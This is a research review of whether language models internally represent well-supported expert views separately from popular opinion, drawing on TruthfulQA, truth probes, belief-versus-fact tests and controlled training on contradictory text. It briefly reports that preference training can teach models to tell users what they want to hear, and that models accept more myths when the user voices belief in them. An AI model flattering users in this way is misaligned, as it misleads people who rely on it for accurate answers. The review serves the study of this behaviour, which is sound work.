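# Whether Language Models Represent Well-Supported Minority Views Separately from Popular Opinion

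## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, using far more writing than any person could read. Many people believe that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, a claim repeated in films and self-help books. Neuroscientists reject it because scans show activity across the whole brain and damage to almost any part of it does some harm. A model's training text includes both the mistake and the correction. Researchers want to know whether the model's internal workings represent only how widespread a claim is, or also, separately, how well the evidence supports it.

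### Four quantities that usually agree

The text frequency of the ten-per-cent claim is how often the training text asserts it. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* describes how popular media kept repeating the claim, and notes that people usually trace it to William James or to a misquotation of Albert Einstein.

The claim's popularity is the share of people in a stated population who believe it. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of American volunteers in which 36% of the general public accepted the claim, compared with 33% of educators and 14% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* cites a Brazilian survey in which 59% of respondents with college degrees accepted it. The claim, perhaps the best-known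 misconception about the brain, was therefore a minority belief in the American sample and a majority belief among the Brazilian graduates.

Expert support is how strongly qualified people favour a claim after judging the evidence. This claim has almost none. Truth is whether the claim is correct, regardless of what anyone writes or thinks.

How often a claim appears in text may not match how many people believe it, because people rarely write down what everybody takes for granted. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) mentions a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. Debunking articles can make a false claim look more popular than it is, because they repeat its words and a count that doesn't separate denials from assertions will include them.

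The four quantities agree for most claims. For example, Paris is the capital of France, nearly everyone thinks it is, and reference books list it as the capital. A model that answers such questions correctly could be tracking any of the four, and more questions of the same kind would not show which. Testing which quantity a model represents therefore requires claims on which the quantities differ.

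### A two-by-two test

The survey by Macdonald and colleagues includes claims that are popular and true, popular and false, unpopular and true, and unpopular and false. The percentages below show how much of the general-public sample accepted each claim.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | "We use our brains 24 h a day" (94%). A model that tracks popularity accepts it; a model that tracks truth accepts it. | "Individuals learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style" (93%). A model that tracks popularity accepts it; a model that tracks truth rejects it. |
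| **Unpopular** | "Boys have bigger brains than girls, on average" (32%). A model that tracks popularity rejects it; a model that tracks truth accepts it. | "When we sleep, the brain shuts down" (1%). A model that tracks popularity rejects it; a model that tracks truth rejects it. |

The learning-styles and brain-size claims distinguish the two models, and a test needs both. A model that habitually answers "false" would reject the learning-styles claim without tracking anything, but it would get the brain-size claim wrong. A model that simply reversed public opinion would get both right but fail on the easy claims, which is a reason to keep those in the test.

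Real models give probabilities, and they may well fall between the two pure types. With enough claims, one can hold truth fixed and vary popularity by testing whether the model's probability for false claims rises with the number of people who believe them. One can also hold popularity fixed by comparing the model's probabilities for true and false claims that equally many people believe.

Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the claim being tested. Of the respondents with many neuroscience courses, 78% accepted the learning-styles claim, slightly more than the 76% of educators who did. Macdonald and colleagues point out that the claim belongs more to research on learning than to neuroscience. Knowing a lot about brains therefore doesn't make someone an expert on this claim.

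### Settled and open cases

The table separates truth from popularity but not from expert support, because whoever fills in the "true" and "false" columns has to rely on what experts have established. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this is hard to avoid. A usable test needs well-settled, unambiguous facts, and for such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by the scientific community and being easy to verify online.

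In a settled case such as the learning-styles claim, experts agree and their answer appears in the training text, but many people believe otherwise. A model could pass a test made of settled cases by representing what is written in encyclopaedias and debunking articles. This result would still be useful because it would show that the model keeps the expert answer apart from the popular one, but it would not show that the model can weigh evidence.

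In an open case, experts disagreed when the training text was written. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude from a test of accuracy claims such as that string theory is the correct framework for quantum gravity, or that Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Nobody can score a model's answer until later evidence settles the matter, and the tester then needs a model whose training text stops before that evidence. Most experiments therefore concern settled cases, and success on these does not guarantee success on open ones.

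"Minority" needs a similar distinction. An expert minority view is one that informed people hold and that most of a stated group, either the public or other experts, rejects. A demographic minority is a group that shares an age, a religion, a language or a region. If a small religious community opposes work on its holy day, a model that represents this has learned a fact about the community, not a claim that the majority got wrong. The reason to attend to the community's view is who holds it, whereas the reason to attend to an expert minority view is the evidence for it. The fact that few people hold a view is not evidence for it, since the 1% who think that the brain shuts down during sleep are also a minority.

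### What next-token training rewards

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a very low one. The training program then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. Pretraining repeats this procedure over an enormous amount of text.

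The penalty does not depend on whether a passage is true. If 70 of every 100 passages on some point state a misconception and 30 state the correction, a model with no other clues minimizes its average loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7. Wagner and Abend therefore treat pretraining as estimating what people write, which they distinguish from estimating what happens. A model completing a sentence about a coin toss may lean towards "heads" because its training text does, regardless of the coin's actual odds.

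Later stages of training change the model's objective, but the new objective still isn't truth. Developers train the model further on example answers, then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. A rater who shares a misconception may well reward an answer that repeats it.

The example above depends on the model having no other clue to go on, but real passages are full of clues. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system can track truth as a means to another goal, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they still get many things right. The question is then how much representing who is right would lower a model's loss.

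Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that reliable sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, so a model can infer from a passage what sort of source is writing and predict the rest accordingly. They contrast this with what they call the classic view, in which a model repeats the most frequent statement. They tested the idea on small models trained on arithmetic by simulated authors, some of whom misused the operators. The models extended a reliable author's correct usage to an operator that author had never used, but only when the training data contained a group of consistently reliable authors. The researchers acknowledge that the shared features might be superficial and that truthful authors do not agree about everything. They define truthful text as text consistent with what most domain experts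 accept, which this report calls expert support.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out the gain exactly in a toy case. Each training example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as a country with its capital and then a person with a nationality. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct; otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that ignores the first pair can give the correct second attribute a probability of only about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair against its memory can tell which kind of example it is reading. When the number of possible attributes is large, this saves on average

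$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of loss on the second attribute. The saving peaks at one bit when $\rho = 0.5$, and at $\rho = 0.99$ it is only about 0.08 bits. Even so, small models trained at $\rho = 0.99$ came to separate true from false examples internally. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the separation appeared after about 7,500.

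In the toy case, the "true" attribute is by definition the one that appears most often with its subject, so the model separates usual attributes from unusual ones and cannot distinguish truth from popularity. If the generator had given France the same wrong capital in most examples, the same mechanism would have treated that capital as the true one.

The argument needs false assertions to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. Two events from the same article were both labelled as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This is fairly weak support, because an event that an article reports as not having happened is only a loose stand-in for a false assertion. A test on Meta's Llama 3 8B is more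 direct. The probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times lower when the two preceding sentences were false than when they were true.

So training can reward a model for learning more than how often each claim is asserted. If sources that are right about geography and vaccines also reject the theory of learning styles, a model can lower its loss by representing that a passage comes from that kind of source. This argument is weaker for open questions. In a physics dispute, for example, both sides write formally and get the settled facts right, so a model can't use style or track record to tell them apart.

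### Activations and linear probes

A model's answers alone cannot settle the question, because a model might represent the expert answer and still give the popular one. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model passes each token through a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often thousands of them. One can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

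A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. To build one for truth, researchers feed the model many statements labelled true or false and record the activations. The probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers, and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a cutoff. The truth direction is the direction in the space along which this total rises. The probe receives only the activations, not the statement itself, and researchers test it on statements not used in training.

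Asking a model a question and probing its activations are both forms of elicitation, meaning ways to get at what the model internally represents, and they can give different answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer (he sang in a band called The Police), while a probe on its activations favours "no". When GPT-J was tested on a collection of true and false assertions, direct questions gave 50.4% correct answers and a probe gave 71.0%. On a set of general yes-or-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements the probe or the model was simply uncertain.

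A probe can fail even when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes. It is harder to say what a successful probe shows.

### Three strengths of the claim

"The model represents expert support separately from popularity" can mean three things, each more demanding than the last.

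In the weakest sense, a model represents a property if a probe can read that property out of its activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria for representation, and this sense corresponds to the one Harding calls information, which requires that the activations carry information about the property. This criterion is easy to meet. In an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a model encoded a property that the experimenters had distributed at random and that was irrelevant to its task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care about what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

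A stronger claim is that the property can be told apart from popularity. To support this claim, the probe has to score the learning-styles claim low and the brain-size claim high, and its scores for false claims should not rise as more people believe them. High accuracy on facts such as capital cities is not evidence that it can do this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes strongly track features that only accompany truth in their training data, such as how likely a response is. More encouragingly, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction of a probe for what people of a past era believed is almost unrelated to the truth direction.

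The strongest claim is that the model uses the property when it produces an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose an experimenter alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they read as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

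Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran an experiment of this type on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and ranked these in two ways, by how much a truth probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that appeared in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, removing shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 9%, while removing random features still flipped almost none. A probe can apparently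 rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

Even the features that affected the model's answers did not behave quite as a representation of truth should. In a run on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. Removing a real representation of expert support should have a more specific effect. If the model's answers still tracked popularity, they would change to "True" for the learning-styles claim and "False" for the brain-size claim, and stay the same for the sleep claim.

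## Popular misconceptions and what models say about them

The simplest way to study the question is to ask a model about common misconceptions, without examining its activations. If the model repeats them, its answers may reflect how often people write them down. A model that avoids them may represent the expert answer separately from the popular one, but it could also score well for other reasons.

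### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the standard test of this kind, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They wanted to find what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. They tried their first questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

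The researchers marked the answers themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 prompted to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The corresponding human figures, 94% and 87%, come from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

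Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This pattern would be expected if models track text frequency, since larger models are better at predicting what people write. Lin and colleagues considered another explanation, that questions filtered against a large model might exploit some other weakness of large models, such as trouble with odd phrasing. They therefore tried questions with the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions, and the larger models did better on those. The results are still consistent with imitation, but they don't show that models repeat a falsehood more readily when more people believe it. Questions were included if at least some people would get them wrong, and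 nobody measured how many.

### Why scores went up

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that scores rise with size even among base models, which have only been pretrained. Chat models still do much better than base models of similar general ability, which the paper attributes to later training that targets truthfulness. On a new version of the test, with one true and one false answer per question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance. For May 2026, Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* lists 81.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but doesn't state which version of the test was used. None of these scores can safely be compared with the 58% from 2021, when people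 marked whole-sentence answers.

Some of the rise may come from models' exposure to the test. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), deliberately training models on TruthfulQA raised their accuracy on it by between 19 and 54 percentage points. To measure how much exposure matters in practice, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category. People couldn't tell the new questions from the old ones, and models trained before TruthfulQA came out scored about the same on both sets. A later model that did significantly better on the published questions had therefore probably benefited, directly or indirectly, from their publication. The largest gap among twenty models was 16 points, while GPT-4's was 11.1 and GPT-3.5's was 13.1.

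Exposure therefore explains part of the gain, though probably not most of it. In 2021 no model did significantly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, and scores have since risen by much more than 16 points, to near-human levels. The share explained by exposure is unknown for models from 2025 and 2026. Parts of the new question set have been online since January 2024, so later models may have trained on those too.

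A model can also pick the true answer because of how it is worded. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's creators released the two-answer version in response, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found a similar flaw in it in *Judging by the Cover*. They described each answer by six superficial features, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. A classifier using only these features distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the audit's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

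Real models may not get their scores this way, but the flaw matters to anyone who uses these questions to train a truth probe. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the *false* answer had the negations and hedging. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, it got 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing.

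A test made of misconceptions is hard to balance, because the correct answer to its questions is so often "no". TruthfulQA concentrates on popular false claims, like the one about learning styles, and was not built to include true claims that most people reject. A model that had only learned to label anything that sounds like folk wisdom as false would do well on it.

### Fifty psychological myths

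*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested models on fifty myths from a 2009 book on popular psychology, for which surveys of belief already existed. The myths include the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that the polygraph accurately detects dishonesty. The human results come from a 2024 study of psychology students, in which 63% believed the first claim and 51% believed the second. The models had to answer "True" or "False" to each myth and then explain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%.

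So these models were not simply reporting what most people think. Koopman and Zuccon are cautious about the reason. The training text may have contained more refutations of the myths than endorsements, so a model that tracked only text frequency would reject them too. A model that habitually answered "false" would also be right about all fifty. And some items are more clearly false than others. Few people would consider "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", which is on the list, as clearly false as the claim that our eyes emit light.

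The user's wording considerably affected how many myths models accepted. They generally accepted the fewest after "I'm very sceptical of" and the most after "I truly believe". Koopman and Zuccon interpret this as a sign that models lean towards agreeing with the user. But the instructions asked whether the statement that followed was true or false, and "I truly believe we only use 10% of our brains" is literally a statement about the speaker, so a model could call it true and still reject the myth.

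In another experiment, Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a short passage for or against each myth, then supplied the passage as background when they asked the question again. When the passages argued against the myths, GPT-4o accepted 8% of them and the other models accepted none. When the passages argued in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models' parameters encode both points of view. That is plausible, but a model could encode both views, and argue for either, without encoding which one is popular and which is well supported.

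### Famous names and common beliefs

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sense of popularity. It scores each option in a multiple-choice question by its Wikipedia page views, so the popular options are famous people, places and things. The researchers had GPT-4o generate twenty wrong answers to each question, then used these to build several versions with the same right answer but different wrong ones. When the right answer to one question was Marie de' Medici, DeepSeek-V2-Lite preferred the more famous Marguerite of Valois.

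The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 874 questions that require combining several facts. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All wrong options more famous than the answer | All wrong options less famous | "None of the above" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
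| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 68.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 | not tested |

Famous wrong options lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by six or seven points and had almost no effect on the scores of the four small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with no connection to the question can be easy to rule out. The largest changes are in the last column, but they also depend on a model's general tendency to choose "None of the above".

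When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, any mistake counts as choosing a more famous option, so even a model that guessed at random would show a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a famous option. The paper's correlation of −0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model favors famous options. The particular wrong options it chose are better evidence. In this condition, it chose one of the two most famous options 66% of the time, compared with about 46% if its mistakes had been spread evenly across the three wrong options.

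The researchers also propose a correction, PopDebias. It treats the probability $p_i$ that a model gives to option $i$ as the product of a pull from fame, $\pi_i$, and whatever the model would otherwise believe, $\phi_i$, and divides the pull out:

$$\phi_i \propto \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}$$

The method estimates how strongly famous options pull a model's answers, based on how famous the options are and how confident the model is, after fitting a few parameters on a small set of questions with known answers. It improved all 22 open models in the study, by as much as 54.1 points where the pull was strong. Some of that improvement may be an artefact of the study's design. If all the wrong options are more famous than the right one, a rule that always picks the least famous option would score 100% without any knowledge of the subject.

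A pull towards famous names is different from a pull towards widely held beliefs. Hardly anyone believes that Marguerite of Valois is the answer to the question above, because hardly anyone has a view on it. Page views measure how many people looked her up, not how many accept a claim about her. Fame and belief sometimes go together, as when people name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the popular claim about learning styles doesn't involve a famous name. Fame is closer to text frequency, though of a name rather than an assertion.

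### Asking what other people believe

A model that represents popularity separately should be able to report that most people believe something it rejects. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested this with 4,407 everyday statements, 2,046 people and 35 models. For each statement, they asked whether the respondent agreed with it and whether most other people would. (Surprisingly popular voting, a rule for combining people's answers, relies on a similar pair of questions.) The models' answers to the two questions differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of 21 people did.

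Nobody knows how often the two answers should differ, though ten per cent sounds low. A sensible person accepts most everyday statements and expects others to accept them too. Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller differences, since a model that is 95% sure of one "yes" and 60% sure of the other gives the same answer twice. Whether the answers differ on the right statements matters more than how often they differ, but aphorisms are a poor test of this because there is no expert verdict on them.

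A survey on climate change offers a misconception with a measurable right answer. Worldwide, 69% of people say that they would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people think that only 43% would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, asked four models to estimate the second figure, the perceived willingness, in each of 125 countries. When the prompt included the country's actual willingness and other data about it, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 points on average, as good as a regression fitted to the survey. Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7, GPT-4o mini by 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15. (Claude's estimates of the gap between actual and perceived willingness correlate at 0.77 with the surveyed gaps, but this flatters it somewhat, because the same figure for actual willingness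 goes into both.)

Adding the true figure to the prompt affected the models' accuracy differently. When given only the names of the countries, GPT-4o mini misestimated what people believe by 9 points. When the researchers added actual willingness, its error rose to 14 points because it gave that number too much weight. Claude's and Llama's errors fell from about 8 points to about 5. Even with the true figure, they gave a much lower estimate of what people believe, which is the sort of separation between fact and popular opinion one would hope to see.

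It is less clear that the models had *stored* the popular belief. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the country names and left the other data in place, the errors barely changed, which suggests that the models inferred the answer from the data in the prompt. The estimates from names alone do draw on training, but they were less accurate, and they are also ambiguous. A model that wrongly estimated, as the public does, that only 43% of people would pay would predict perceptions well without distinguishing them from reality. Ruling this out would require also asking the model how many people would actually pay.

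### Telling belief from fact

KaBLE, a test by James Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, seems at first to show that models can't separate what even one person believes from what is true. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes 13,000 questions put to 24 models. In Zou's example, a user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering the question. The published paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model designed for reasoning, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

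A later experiment suggests a more mundane cause, the wording of the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", for which the answer is always yes, and varied the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

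Nguyen and Salim think that the models were checking whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. When the models reasoned in writing about false claims, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time if the reasoning checked the facts and 75.8% of the time if it didn't. That is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think", and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the attention from the answer to the claim raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. The other nine models showed little or no such benefit.

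The models could mostly do the task once it was clear which question to answer. Even a perfect score would not directly show whether a model represents how popular a belief is, because the prompt states the user's belief and the model only needs to read it. A model has to draw on something it learned in training to report how many people believe in learning styles.

### What behaviour can show about representation

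When a model correctly reports that a claim is false and also that most people believe it, it must have had enough information to produce both answers, but those answers don't show how the model represents the information. Three different kinds of model would give the same answers about famous myths. One might represent how well supported a claim is separately from how popular it is. Another might have learned only that the claim appears with phrases such as "it is a common myth that", and use them to answer both questions. A third might represent the expert verdict and estimate popularity from a general rule, for example that people tend to believe catchy claims about the brain.

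To narrow down the explanations, researchers could take surveyed claims of all four kinds in the two-by-two test and ask a language model whether each is correct and what share of people accept it. Claims that nobody has written a debunking article about would be the most informative, since the language model can't rely on the word "myth" to judge them. If its judgments of truth stayed accurate while its estimates of popularity followed the surveys, the second model would be an unlikely explanation. The third would be harder to rule out, because a good enough rule of thumb also produces good estimates.

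Failures are even weaker evidence, because a model can have what it needs to answer correctly and still give the wrong answer when it mistakes the task, as the results with KaBLE's questions show. Lin and colleagues had already noted that researchers would find it hard to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it fails to give, which is one reason to train probes on true and false statements. Koopman and Zuccon, who are uncertain why models reject myths, propose a different approach, which is to control the training text so that researchers know how often each claim and each refutation appears in it.

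## Models trained on text that contradicts itself

Researchers who write the training text themselves know how often it gives each answer. Suppose 100 documents answer the same question and 30 give the right answer. If the other 70 are split evenly among seven wrong answers, each wrong answer appears ten times and the right one is still the most common. If all 70 give the same wrong answer, it is more than twice as common as the right one.

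A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 in both cases, but its most likely answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A model can therefore favor the right answer when mistakes are scattered, without representing anything about evidence. Popular misconceptions are usually coherent errors, as in the second case, where the 70 wrong documents agree. The question is whether anything in training can raise the right answer's probability above its frequency, and whether this still works when the wrong documents agree.

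### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, a step goes wrong arbitrarily, giving 2x + 11 for example. In the version with a coherent error, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type make the same mistake. If the mistake is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, the answer here is 2x + 5.

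Krestnikov measured how much of the model's probability went to the right solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the random-error program could have generated for that problem, about twelve on average. Only one of them is in the training text, where it appears as often as the right solution. A model that reproduces those frequencies therefore scores exactly 50%.

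The table shows the results for models of four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The last column uses a more common measure, the percentage of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the right solution than to the one wrong solution in the training text.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, coherent error | Pairs won, random errors |
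|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 71.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 84.1 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 89.2 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 87.4 |

The largest model gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, nine points more than that solution's frequency, but showed no preference when the error was coherent. The figures for coherent errors fall slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the largest model gave the right one 49.3%.

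The low shares of the smaller models don't show that they favoured errors, because small models also assign probability to solutions absent from their training data. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the share should have been 100%. The largest model reached 99.7%, but the smallest reached only 64.1%. This effect could hide a small preference for the right answer in the smaller models.

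The effect at 86 million parameters appeared again on a second set of problems (59.4%). Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, which used a newer design, gave the right solution 54% to 57% of the time. A 413-million-parameter model with the older design scored only 51%, so the effect may depend partly on the design.

### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

The last column of the table makes the preference look much stronger and present at every size. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions contain an error but can't predict which error. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among twelve wrong ones, about 0.04 each. The right solution then wins almost every comparison with a single wrong one, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. Likewise, in the 100-document example, the right answer beats each scattered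 error by 30 to 10 but appears in only 30% of the documents.

Krestnikov demonstrated this by varying the number of false rules. With one false rule for each type of problem, the smallest model favoured the right solution in 47% of pairs. When each problem's error came from one of two rules, chosen at random, the figure rose to 79%, but the right solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov used the rise to 79% as the main evidence for an explanation of why models prefer right answers, but later withdrew that argument.

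That explanation, which gives the paper its title, was that training might favour answers that compress better. One rule summarises all the right answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. If so, a false rule that takes more memory should get less probability. Krestnikov tested false rules that add a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, with tables of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so longer tables did not help the right answer.

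The first of those figures is an exception to the main finding. A table with one entry adds the same number every time, so the error is perfectly coherent, but models of every size still assigned the right answer more than half the probability, including 62.6% in the smallest model. This rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so it remains unclear when a model will favor the right answer over a coherent error.

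### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

The equal numbers above don't match the opening example, where the 30 right documents are a minority. Krestnikov also trained models of 86 million parameters on text with two or four random errors for each right solution.

| Wrong solutions per right one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share | Measured share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
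| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

The right solution received more probability than its frequency would predict, even when it was outnumbered four to one. This excess grows from row to row, but Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for the right solution does not shrink as errors become more frequent. The first row is below 59.0% because these runs used a less strict selection of problems.

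When the wrong solutions all follow one coherent false rule, a model usually favours whichever rule is more common in its training text. When right solutions made up 40% of the text, a model of 3.5 million parameters favoured the false rule in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 85% when right solutions made up 30% of the text, as in the opening example, and to 90% when they made up 20%. Comparing pairs is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer to which the model could assign probability.

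Wrong answers can also vary and still be predictable. In a further experiment, Krestnikov chose each error in the training text from a table of ten numbers, using a digit in the problem to pick the entry. The errors looked scattered, but a model could learn which one to expect. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the right answer's share was 43% to 45%, compared with at least 54% for random errors. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47% to 50%.

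In a model of 474 million parameters, the right answer still beat the wrong answer that the digit picked out, by 65% to 35%, so the result doesn't show that these models had adopted the false system. The right answer's share could have fallen simply because the model was less sure of its arithmetic. But the result suggests that varied errors protect the right answer only if they are hard to predict. Folk remedies for a cold may vary by country, for example, but a model that can infer a writer's country can predict the remedy.

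A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem from the problem itself, which it can't do for facts such as the capital of France. Krestnikov therefore also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, consistently replacing each name with another, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so a consistent falsehood did as well as the truth, as it had in arithmetic.

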